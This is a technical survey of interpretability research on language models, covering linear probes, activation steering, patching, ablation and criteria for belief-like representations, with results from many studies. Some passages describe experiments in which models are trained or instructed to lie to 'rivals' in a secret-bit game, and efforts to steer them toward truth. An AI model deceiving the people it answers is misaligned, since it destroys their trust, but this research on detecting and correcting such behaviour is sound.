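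The probes predicted retractions, although their training labels only recorded whether other answers were correct. Their success would be unsurprising if the researchers had trained them on retractions, because a retraction often starts within a few words of the answer, and the hidden state at that point probably contains information about it. General uncertainty doesn't explain the result, because measures of it predicted retractions much less well.

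An intervention supports the researchers' interpretation. When they shifted the hidden state at the end of the answer towards the "incorrect" side, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including many correct ones. The researchers also made Llama-3.1-8B's judgement more accurate by fine-tuning it to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. It then rejected 85% of the wrong answers to new questions of the same kind, and the original probes, without retraining, predicted correctness better than before.

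Wang's probes found many confident errors, which they should have missed if they measured only the model's judgement, since the model presumably treats those answers as true. The training examples may explain why these results differ from Yang and Jia's. Yang and Jia trained their probes on ordinary questions with wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo. A model can probably recognize most of those answers as wrong, so its judgement and the truth would rarely differ in the training data. Wang trained on each model's own errors, including the confident ones, so the probes could learn whatever marks those errors in questions about company filings. What they learned was specific to that task. When Wang applied them to another set of financial questions, their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and they usually did worse than the model's own output signals.

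## Steering along the direction a probe finds

A linear probe measures a hidden state's position along a direction. Researchers can push the state along that direction while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. If the model uses what the probe measures, a push towards "no" should make "no" more likely. Such pushes sometimes change answers, as when Yang and Jia induced retractions, but a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well steering along its direction works.

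### The push and its controls

Steering replaces a hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the chosen direction and α is the dose. Suppose $v$ is a linear probe's weight vector $w$ scaled to length 1. The probe's own output then changes by a fixed amount:

$$w \cdot h' + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

Steering a model's activations along a probe's direction changes the probe's score. This follows from the probe's formula, whether or not the model uses the direction. A steering experiment therefore has to measure something the model computes afterwards, such as its log-odds δ or the answer it writes.

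Doses from different studies aren't comparable. Cox and colleagues use the full difference between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state, so a dose of 1 moves one average to the other, and they tried doses up to 20. Most other teams scale the direction to length 1, so the effect of a given dose depends on how long the hidden states are. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) reports that a dose of 1.5 was about 17% of the hidden state's length at the relevant layers. Jayabahu tried pushes more than twice as long as a typical hidden state.

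Large pushes can damage the model's reasoning, and on yes/no questions this damage can make the push seem to control the answer. If a push leaves the model guessing at random on a fraction $q$ of the questions, about $q/2$ of its answers will change, rising to about half if it guesses on every question.

The usual control is a steering vector of the same length in a random direction, often one at right angles to $v$. Only the effect beyond this control counts as evidence for $v$. The control is probably too lenient, though, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with anything the model uses. A direction for some unrelated property would be a stricter control. Researchers can also reverse the sign of the steering vector, which should reverse the effect.

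Automatic scoring can also count damaged text as a success. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards following the developer's instructions when the user's instructions contradicted them. Without steering, the model did so 13.2% of the time. One steering setting appeared to raise the rate to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the responses were stuck in repetition loops. The team then counted only intact responses.

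### A small shift in the log-odds

Zhang and colleagues ran a steering pilot on the model from their template experiments. They added the direction of a ridge readout for δ to the last token's hidden state at layer 24, where steering had the clearest effect, and recomputed δ from the model's probabilities for the full verdict lines.

| Dose | Mean shift in δ | Median shift in δ | States that moved as intended | Preferences that flipped |
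|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 60.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.069 | 67.6% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.115 | 0.160 | 68.0% | 1.6% |

The average margin before steering was about 2.58, and the largest dose moved it 0.115 closer to zero, about 4% of the way. For a state with that average margin, this shift lowers the favoured answer's probability from 93.0% to 92.2%. In a small test with complete responses, steering left the format intact and changed no final answers.

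The mean shift is also slightly smaller than the 0.125 error the team found when checking its scoring. The average effect is probably real, because random errors would largely cancel out over many states and the shift grew with every increase in dose. However, there were few flips, and some of them could still be due to rounding errors in near ties.

A second experiment steered individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The researchers first looked for heads whose outputs predicted δ well, and found some with correlations of up to 0.969. They then compared pushes at these heads with pushes at randomly chosen ones, all at a dose of 16:

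| Heads | Direction | Mean shift in δ | Median shift in δ | States that moved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at predicting δ | readout | 0.026 | 0.026 | 59.7% |
| Random | readout | 0.070 | 0.025 | 63.4% |
| Best at predicting δ | random | −0.020 | −0.002 | 48.8% |

The heads that predicted δ best steered no better than random heads. The random heads had a higher mean shift, but the medians were almost equal, so a few large shifts must account for the difference. The choice of direction mattered somewhat, since steering along random directions did not produce the intended shift. This comparison is useful because the layer 24 results include no random control of their own.

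Zhang and colleagues conclude that δ is locally sensitive to the direction, but that steering along it does not reliably control the answer. This is fair, but the pilot is a weak test of whether the model uses the state, because it changed one token at a time, and in many responses the earlier tokens already contained the total that decides the verdict.

### Steering every token of the reasoning

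Cox and colleagues obtained much larger effects. Their probes had predicted the answers of five small models from the last token before the reasoning, almost perfectly on two of the four tasks. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden state of every token the model generated, at the layer where the probe worked best. On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed "yes" answers towards "no" and "no" answers towards "yes".

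For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering by the same amount along orthogonal directions. The flip rate for orthogonal steering levelled off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because orthogonal steering changed fewer of their answers. At high steering strengths, a growing share of responses contained no readable answer, and the team left out settings with fewer than 20 readable answers.

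Steering also changed what the models wrote before the answer. On one sports question, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer steering had pushed it towards. Cox and colleagues argue that a model needs intact reasoning to invent a premise that fits its conclusion, so general damage to the model can't explain such cases.

These cases were a minority, however. Another model, GPT-5-mini, classified the reasoning in responses where steering had produced a wrong answer. This is how it classified a random sample of 200:

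| Premises | Answer follows from them | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Some false | yes | 47 |
| All true | no | 40 |
| Some false | no | 108 |
| All true | yes (probably a classification error) | 5 |

More than half of the sampled responses had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which looks more like damage to the model. These responses became more common with stronger steering.

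In one of the 40 responses with true premises, a model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. Cox and colleagues suggest, based on these 40 responses, that the direction can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. But they also steered the tokens of the answer itself, and they acknowledge that this may simply have made "yes" more likely at the end.

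Steering began only after the colon, which also limits what the experiment shows about early decisions. The probe had read the state at the colon, before the reasoning, and steering left that state unchanged in every run. The results show that steering along the direction throughout the response can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses its pre-reasoning state to reach it. Steering only at the colon would test that more directly. As a separate improvement, Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase.

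The direction may also represent something more general than an answer. When the researchers multiplied the direction for the anachronism-spotting task by the output matrix, the highest-scoring words included "impossible". Steering along such a direction could change the model's answer by changing how it evaluates the sentence.

Steering had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Its flip rates were hardly distinguishable from those of the orthogonal control, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. They speculate that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models depend more on the text they write. With only one such model tested, it's also possible that steering needed a different layer or strength.

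### Changing the text instead

Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning directly. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In a separate test, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. The table shows how often the answer changed, as a range across the five models:

| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning made misleading |
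|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On questions about anachronisms, the models usually gave the same answer without the reasoning, but misleading reasoning usually changed it. Their answers about social behaviour were just as predictable before the reasoning but much harder to change, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show how easily a model's answer can be changed.

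This test also bears on claims that the text after an early decision has no effect on the answer. In an ordinary response, the reasoning mostly agrees with the early preference, so we can't tell whether the model would keep that preference if the reasoning contradicted it.

### Directions for correctness and truth

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then added the probe's direction at every token while the models answered 617 held-out questions. Qwen2-7B got 56% of them wrong without steering, 61% at a steering strength of −5 and 52% at +5. The reported effect of 9.1 percentage points is the difference between the two steered error rates, so steering lowered the error rate by only about 4 points compared with no steering. Random and orthogonal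 directions changed the error rate by less than 1 point. Across six models, the difference between negative and positive steering ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

The reversed sign and the small control effects make this good evidence that the direction influences answers, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. Correct answers on TruthfulQA often reject a popular belief, so a general push towards scepticism might reduce errors without giving the model better access to the facts. This explanation is more plausible because probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets.

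Liu tried to correct errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on medical exam questions it usually answered correctly. The model answered each question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", provided that the reasoning was longer than 200 tokens, as it nearly always was. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

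None of 29 steering setups reliably raised accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Steering did change many answers, 38–56% of them in three setups that Liu examined in detail. In two of those, it turned right answers into wrong ones at least twice as often as the reverse. The probe's confidence about a response also had no relation to the effect of steering on it (a correlation of −0.002). To check the software, Liu steered the model along a direction for refusing requests, and this worked.

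The weak probe can't fully explain why steering failed. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy, but steering along its direction changed the model's accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. Part of the problem may be that steering adds the same vector on every question, while correcting the answers requires changing B to A on one question and B to D on another. Since the vector contains no information about the question, it can succeed only if it somehow lets the model use its own knowledge of the right option.

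Jayabahu's secret-bit game, in which the model should lie only to rivals, has two possible answers, which reduces that difficulty. Steering the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B along the direction from the probe trained on both ally and rival trials still hardly ever made it tell rivals the truth, with pushes up to 1.35 times the typical length of a hidden state. A reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B responded only to a larger push. At 2.18 times the typical length, it told rivals the truth on 57% of the trials where the bit was 1.

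Jayabahu also compared two directions in a Gemma-2-9B model that had been instructed to deceive, again on trials where the bit was 1. At layer 32, steering along the direction from the probe trained on both ally and rival trials moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 37% and 52%. The direction trained only on ally trials moved it between 16% and 93%, even though it was worse at detecting truth. A possible explanation comes from the two-coordinate model of a hidden state in the earlier section on wrong answers, in which the ally-trained direction has a component along the output and training on both kinds of trial removes it. This makes the probe a better detector of truth, but it may also remove the part of the direction that changes the answer.

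Even the successful pushes don't show that the model uses the true bit. Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial at a given dose, so a push that only makes the model say "1" more often would also make its answers truthful more often on trials where the bit is 1. Consistent with this, pushing along the better truth direction never produced a truthful answer on the instructed model's trials where the bit was 0.

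### When the direction controls one answer and not another

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, tested whether a direction that affects one type of answer also affects another. They showed scenes from a grid world to four vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In these scenes, characters hold levers that open gates for a traveller. In separate questions, they asked the models whether a character had seen the traveller cross and whether the character should now release the lever. Probes for what the character had seen were 78–94% accurate.

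The researchers steered 56 attention heads at once along this belief direction, at the last token of the question. The table shows how often the answer differed between a positive and a negative push of equal size, over 144 scenarios with the same character:

| Model | Belief answers | Action answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.3% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41.0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 31.9% | 5.6% |

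The belief answers are a positive control because they show that steering affected something the model uses. The same steering hardly affected the action answers. Majumdar and colleagues also steered at other token positions, tried 12 different prompts and tested the steering code on unrelated image questions. None of these checks explained the result. Even without steering, the models gave nearly the same advice for a given character regardless of what that character had seen. The most likely interpretation is that the models represented the belief but didn't use it to choose an action.

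Counting flips can miss smaller effects. If the models strongly favoured "don't release", steering could weaken that preference considerably without changing any answers. The researchers note that the action answers were mixed before steering, but the models could still have strongly preferred one answer in each scenario. Measuring the log-odds, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show whether the preference changed at all.

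Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, steered how a model responds to an error in its reasoning. They inserted a mistake into a correct chain of thought from Gemma-2-9B, cut off the rest and made the model continue. Some continuations silently ignored the mistake, some corrected it and some followed it to a wrong answer. Probes could predict which would happen. One at layer 10 predicted whether the model would silently ignore the mistake with 79.4% accuracy, about 12 points above the majority baseline.

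Pushing along a single probe direction at layer 21 changed none of the 726 cases of silent bypass, and neither did pushing along random directions. At the strongest setting, a combination of eight directions changed the type of 14 of the 57 continuations that followed the mistake (24.6%), while no single direction changed more than 5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the combination could be anywhere from 15% to 37%. These probes predict a type of behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, so the result is only indirectly relevant to steering a yes/no preference.

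*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) also reports a null result, in a study of gambling and investment choices. People's appetite for risk depends on whether an earlier gain or loss is final or still only on paper. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished the two situations, including in new prompts. They steered both ways along this direction while the model chose how much to bet. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered. A real effect of the direction should have reversed when they reversed the steering. Steering also interfered with the required answer format, so some of the parsed bets may be unreliable.

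### Why a good readout can steer badly

Several directions can separate the same states equally well but affect the model differently. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found this when they trained three types of linear probe to predict which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. The probes reached accuracies of up to 97%, but their directions had little in common, and two of the three pairs were almost at right angles. In a steering test with four kinds of conflict, the direction that separated the outcomes best raised compliance with the developer from 13.2% to only 15.6%. The average of four separate probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. None of those four probes worked nearly as well alone at the steering strength where the researchers compared them. Even with the averaged direction, compliance stayed near zero in two of the eight combinations they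 tested.

Most of a push along a probe's direction can be wasted even when the probe reads the answer preference perfectly. Suppose 100 coordinates of a hidden state each contain a copy of the preference, and later layers use only one of them. A ridge probe trained on these states spreads its weights evenly across the copies, because that keeps the weights small. A push of length 8 along the probe's direction then changes each coordinate by only 0.8, and most of the push goes into copies that later layers don't use.

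Weak doses plausibly explain Zhang and colleagues' result. Their mean shift grew roughly in proportion to the dose, and if that continued, it would cover the average margin at a dose of about 180. Nobody knows whether the model would still write coherent text at that dose. Liu's and Jayabahu's null results are harder to explain this way, because Liu's steering changed many answers without improving accuracy, and Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma model kept lying even when the added vector was longer than the model's own hidden states.

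The effect of steering probably also depends on which tokens are steered. Zhang and colleagues steered one token. Cox and colleagues steered all the generated tokens, as did Cho and colleagues, and both groups saw larger effects. When only one token is steered, the model can still attend to the unchanged states of earlier tokens and recompute the answer. In the parity template, steering should therefore have more effect before the model writes the total than afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' averages combine states from different points in the response, so they can't show whether this happens.

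Steering against medical errors may have failed in Liu's experiments because the model also uses the error directions for other parts of its reasoning, so any push disturbs them. About 88% of the directions for medical errors lay along a general difference between correct and incorrect responses. Pushing along this shared part towards the average correct response lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Refusal, which Liu could steer, shared almost nothing with the error directions. Comparing one direction that steers with one that doesn't is weak evidence for a general rule. However, a learned nonlinear intervention raised accuracy by 2.8 points, which suggests that some of the useful signal can be separated from the rest.

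The remaining possibility is that the model doesn't use the state. Majumdar and colleagues' action answers are the best evidence for this, because the same push changed the belief answers. Without such a positive control, a failed push could mean either that the model doesn't use the state or that it can replace the state with information from elsewhere. Steering also creates hidden states that the model might never produce on its own, which makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. Replacing a state with one from a real run avoids much of this problem.

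## Replacing or removing states, and the standard for causal use

Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, or from another point in the same run. Ablation deletes part of a state, usually one direction. Unlike a steered state, a patched state comes from the model's own computation, so its features at least occur together naturally.

The model that wrote 75 for 47 + 38 then wrongly answered "no". If researchers patch in the states from a run where it wrote 85 and the verdict becomes "yes", those states were enough to change the verdict, given the rest of the run. If they delete the direction that encodes the sum and the verdict changes, the model probably needed that direction. If the deletion doesn't change the verdict, the model may still use the sum, because it can read a copy elsewhere or add the numbers again.

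Let $h$ be the state in the run, $h^*$ the state from the donor run, and $d$ a direction of length 1. The three basic edits are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{patching the whole state:}\quad & h' = h^* \\
\text{patching one direction:}\quad & h' = h + \big(d \cdot (h^* - h)\big)\,d \\
\text{ablating one direction:}\quad & h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d
\end{aligned}
$$

### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed using ablation to test whether a model uses the properties that a probe can recover. They removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much this hurt its ability to predict words. A probe's success at recovering a property was not correlated with the property's importance for this task.

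*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap within a single probe. The study split hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features mattered to both the probe and the model's output, and others only to the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the output much more often than ablating equally many probe-only or random features, and the text stayed coherent. A probe's weights alone therefore don't identify the features a model uses.

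Equal-sized comparison sets matter because any deletion can do damage. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) takes the same precaution with small models that process nested brackets, comparing each probe-identified subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension. Patching then showed that the second layer's attention was the step that mattered, because inserting states from an intact run into a corrupted one had no effect before it and fully restored the answer after it.

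Ablation can also show that a model uses a direction when steering does not. Liu's steering failed to correct medical errors, but erasing the decodable direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and this damage was specific to that direction. The model's computation therefore appears to depend on information along it. Patching can also have an effect where steering has none. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models represent syntax, found that steering along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, while patching whole states at particular layers changed the model's behaviour.

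### An effect that the model never produces

Patching a single direction can create an effect that is absent from normal runs. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A state with two coordinates is enough to show how it works. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0 in real runs, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher patches the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a "no" run into a "yes" run:

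| State | First coordinate (ignored) | Second coordinate (used) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" run | 1 | 0 |
| "No" run | −1 | 0 |
| After patching the whole state | −1 | 0 |
| After patching the direction | 0 | −1 |

Patching the whole state has no effect on the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Patching only the direction changes the second coordinate to −1, so the answer may flip. The researcher might conclude that the model stores its answer along this direction, although the real difference between the two runs never affects the output. The edit is no larger than the natural difference between the states, so checking its size wouldn't reveal the problem.

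Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a task where a model must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares their figures. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole activation didn't reduce it (the corresponding figure was −8%). The illusion also occurred with subspaces of 100 dimensions. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

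A probe trained on the states in the table would put no weight on the second coordinate, because it never varies. The risk of an illusion is greater when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the output, since this method tends to select any direction that changes the answer. They can check the result by patching the whole state at the same place. A larger effect from one direction than from the whole state suggests an illusion but does not prove one, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine showed the same pattern.

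Judging a patch by its effect on a readout can also be misleading. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patching each of three components of a model shifted a readout of the donor's language by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63). But the effects on the margin between the donor's language and a distractor were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35, with the largest about seven times the smallest.

### Swapping the candidate a model is about to name

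Han and colleagues patched whole states in DecisionDepth, the rule-chain task where their probes had recovered the next candidate far better than the final answer. They took the layer-20 state just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, B, and replaced it with the state from just before it named another, C, in the same response. They then recorded which candidate came next:

| Replacement state | Runs | Next candidate is C | Next candidate is B |
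|---|---|---|---|
| None | 397 | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before C | 397 | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 397 | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From another mention of B | 162 | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Original plus noise of matching size | 397 | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the donor state was about to produce. They also show that noise is a weak control for patching, because noise almost never displaced B, while a real state from a random position displaced it in nearly half the runs. A researcher who had compared the swap only with noise would have mistaken disruption that any misplaced state can cause for an effect of the candidate's identity.

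Han and colleagues point out that the swap's success on the next word should almost be expected, because the state just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it. Moving that state to another place where the model is about to write a name should therefore often move the name too. The swap confirms that the model uses the state to write its next words.

The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped runs and 0.3% of the untouched ones, which is about two runs and one run respectively. So the state that controlled the next candidate had almost no observed effect on the final answer. However, the model still had the question, the rules and the rest of its reasoning, so it could still reach the same answer after naming the wrong candidate once. The experiment can't show whether changing another state at that point, or the same state at several tokens, would have changed the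 answer. Han and colleagues call it exploratory because they designed it after a steering test had failed its check, and they set no limit in advance for how small an effect would count as none.

### Replacing the end of the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues replaced more than one token's states in their grid-world experiments. Their window covered up to 12 tokens at the end of a partial chain of thought, just before they forced gpt-oss-20b to choose a move. A readout at this window predicted how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used length. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended move:

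| Edit to the window | Intended move |
|---|---|
| Steering towards a move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replacing a low-dimensional part with the donor's | 0% |
| Replacing the whole states with the donor's, at the best layer | 20.8% |

The whole states therefore had some influence that the low-dimensional part lacked. But the readout measured how concentrated the model's preference was, not which move it favoured, and a state can encode "almost certain" without encoding "left". So this isn't a case where an accurate readout of the move failed to control it.

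Changing the text had a much stronger effect. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one decision with partial reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move an average probability of 0.60–0.67, and the original move only 0.13–0.16. They also added a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the forced choice every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed 9.6% of choices.

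The comparison between transplanting text and patching hidden states mainly shows how small a part of the computation the patch replaced. The patch changed the states of at most 12 tokens at one layer, while a transplanted passage changes the states of all its tokens at every layer. The results don't show that text matters more than hidden states, because text acts through hidden states.

### Moving reasoning states into a direct answer

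To get labels for their probes, Mehrafarin and Konstas patched states from a chain of thought into the last token of the direct-answer prompt, at a late layer. If the model then answered correctly, they called the state "recovering". On average over 25 tasks, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Without any patch, the models answered 46% and 52% of these questions correctly. A typical patch therefore lowered accuracy, probably because a late state mostly determines the next word. A state from the middle of a sentence makes the model continue that sentence. Some recovering states may come from just before the chain wrote the correct answer. Their success would then be expected for the same reason, as it was with Han and colleagues' swap.

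The researchers then averaged each question's recovering states and subtracted half the average of its failed ones. Before the model answered, they rotated its last state to point in this direction while keeping its length:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
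| Direct answer, rotated to the average of its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

The direction outperforms the chain of thought it came from, but the researchers used the correct answer to build it. A long chain gives them hundreds of states to try. On a question with two options, some of those states will probably produce the correct option by luck, and the researchers then use the label to select them. The model doesn't have that label when it answers alone. The task's average direction didn't help, and Liu's steering also failed with a single vector for every question.

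The failed-state comparison shows that the labels matter, but it doesn't show that the method controls which answer the model gives, because accuracy can fall when the model gives a particular wrong answer or when it writes something useless. A stronger test would build a direction from states that produce one chosen wrong answer and see whether the model then gives that answer. If it did, the method would control which answer the model gives, whether or not that answer is true.

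### Deleting the answer's direction

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used ablation to support their claim that models often settle on an answer well before the text reaches it. They took the answer word's direction from the output matrix and edited the last token's state at one of four layers:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(d \cdot h)\,d$$

Setting α to 1 removes the direction. But the team also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The edit multiplies the component along $d$ by $(1-\alpha)$, so an α of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large, which is closer to strong steering than to deletion.

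The outcome they measured was whether the final answer switched between correct and incorrect. These are the highest rates across the four layers:

| Model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Planning (ProsQA) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12% | 38% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 55% | 10% |

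The 55% comes from 11 of 20 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The 55% is also the highest rate among 48 combinations of model, task and layer, 32 of which had rates of 10% or less.

A switch in correctness doesn't show control over which answer the model gives. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model normally got 98.3% of the planning questions right, so nearly all of its switches must have been from right to wrong. Garbled text also counts as wrong, and Li and colleagues' examples include outputs that break down into repeated fragments of a made-up answer word. In another example, the model kept its sentence structure but wrote "impu" for "impus" and "wumpu" for "wumpus", so it seems to have lost the ability to spell its answer rather than chosen a different one.

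This is likely because the chosen direction sets the word's logit, so removing or reversing it in a late layer will tend to lower the word's probability, whichever answer the model has selected. Li and colleagues interpret the result as support for the claim that the answer direction is causally relevant, which is reasonable if they mean relevant to writing the answer. To show that the model had selected the answer, they would need to repeat the test with synonyms, or with answer letters whose meanings change between questions. Ablating an unrelated word's direction at the same strength would show how much of the effect is general damage.

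### Control without a readable answer

Steering can also work when the answer can't be decoded. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which represent a task such as turning a word into its opposite. Adding a function vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without being told to. This often worked even when the correct answer couldn't be read at any layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to earlier layers. The answer was readable but steering failed in only 3 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models.

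A trained probe might have found the answer where the lens didn't, so the study shows only that a state can control the answer when this lens can't read the answer from it. A more basic reason for the mismatch is that a function vector needs to contain only the task, and later layers can then work out the answer from the word in the prompt. Likewise, a state that makes a model carry the one in 47 + 38 could change the verdict without containing "yes" or "no". Researchers who looked for causes only among states where an answer is readable would miss it.

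### Matching the states to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, a framework Geiger and colleagues set out in 2021, gives a stricter standard than asking whether a patch changes the output. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm the model might be using and says which hidden states hold each variable. Patching the states for one variable should then change the model's output exactly as changing that variable would change the algorithm's result.

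Suppose a model decides whether the sum of four numbers is even by taking the last digit of each pair's sum and checking whether the two digits add up to an even number. For 47 + 38 and 52 + 31, the digits are 5 and 3, so the verdict is yes. In a donor run with 41 + 36 and 50 + 32, they are 7 and 2, so the verdict is no. The researcher now moves the states that supposedly hold the first digit:

| What the moved states hold | Result in the recipient run | Predicted verdict |
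|---|---|---|
| The first digit | 7 + 3 = 10 | yes |
| The verdict | "no" from the donor | no |

A probe might recover the verdict from these states under either hypothesis, since it could combine the digit with other information in them. The patch distinguishes the two hypotheses because they predict different results. A researcher who counted only changed verdicts would see no change in the first row and might conclude that the states have no effect. Causal abstraction requires many such swaps, including ones where the verdict should stay the same.

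Han and colleagues say they don't claim to meet this standard. A comparable experiment for the log-odds δ would move a state with a known preference into a run with the opposite preference. If the state holds that preference, the verdict should match it even when the sums already written stay the same. The researcher would also have to show that the patch did more than insert the next word, for example by patching well before the verdict and changing the answer labels between runs.

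### What a belief would require

A state that controls the verdict might not be a belief, since a bias towards the word "yes" also controls verdicts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Levinstein and Herrmann developed the conditions after finding problems with probes for truth. In an earlier paper, they retested a method whose probes separated true from false statements with over 80% accuracy. The training data contained claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to 40–60%, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. More varied data would help with negation but leave a deeper problem. Researchers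 can only label claims that are already settled, and on those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe could learn one of those properties instead.

The accuracy condition requires a representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. It allows false beliefs, so δ can still meet it despite favouring the wrong answer in most of the runs where Zhang and colleagues' model made a mistake. δ does well just before the verdict, since the model answered every parity question correctly, but strong early values of δ on the same questions were right only about half the time. Calling those early values beliefs would mean attributing to the model confident opinions about sums it hadn't worked out.

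Coherence requires related claims to get compatible values. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" computed from δ always add up to 1 because the formula divides by their total, so a test of coherence has to compare different questions. If a model gives "the first sum is greater" a probability of 0.7 and "the total is even" 0.6, it should give their conjunction between 0.3 and 0.6. Reversing a question should reverse the sign of δ. Zhang and colleagues' main conditions include neither test. Scoring the bare answer word instead of the full verdict line sometimes changed which answer δ favoured, which is a larger change than rephrasing should cause in a belief.

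The third condition, uniformity, is that one decoding method works across subjects. Anyone can compute δ by the same formula for any yes/no question, once they have chosen the wordings. But the readout that recovers δ from a hidden state transferred poorly even between versions of the parity task, though a readout trained on all three versions worked on each. Herrmann and Levinstein expect what counts as uniform to change as decoding methods improve, so the poor transfer of a simple linear readout isn't conclusive. It does mean that nobody can yet assume this readout measures the same thing on a new subject.

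In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) give a further reason not to treat one probe's output as a belief. They trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter model and compared failed reasoning attempts that one step had made unrecoverable with failed attempts that could still have succeeded. One probe gave the unrecoverable attempt the higher score in 76% of random pairs, the other in 40%. The probes differed in their labels and in several details of training. If both scores measured the model's confidence in its answer, the model would tend to be both more and less confident in the unrecoverable attempts than in the others.

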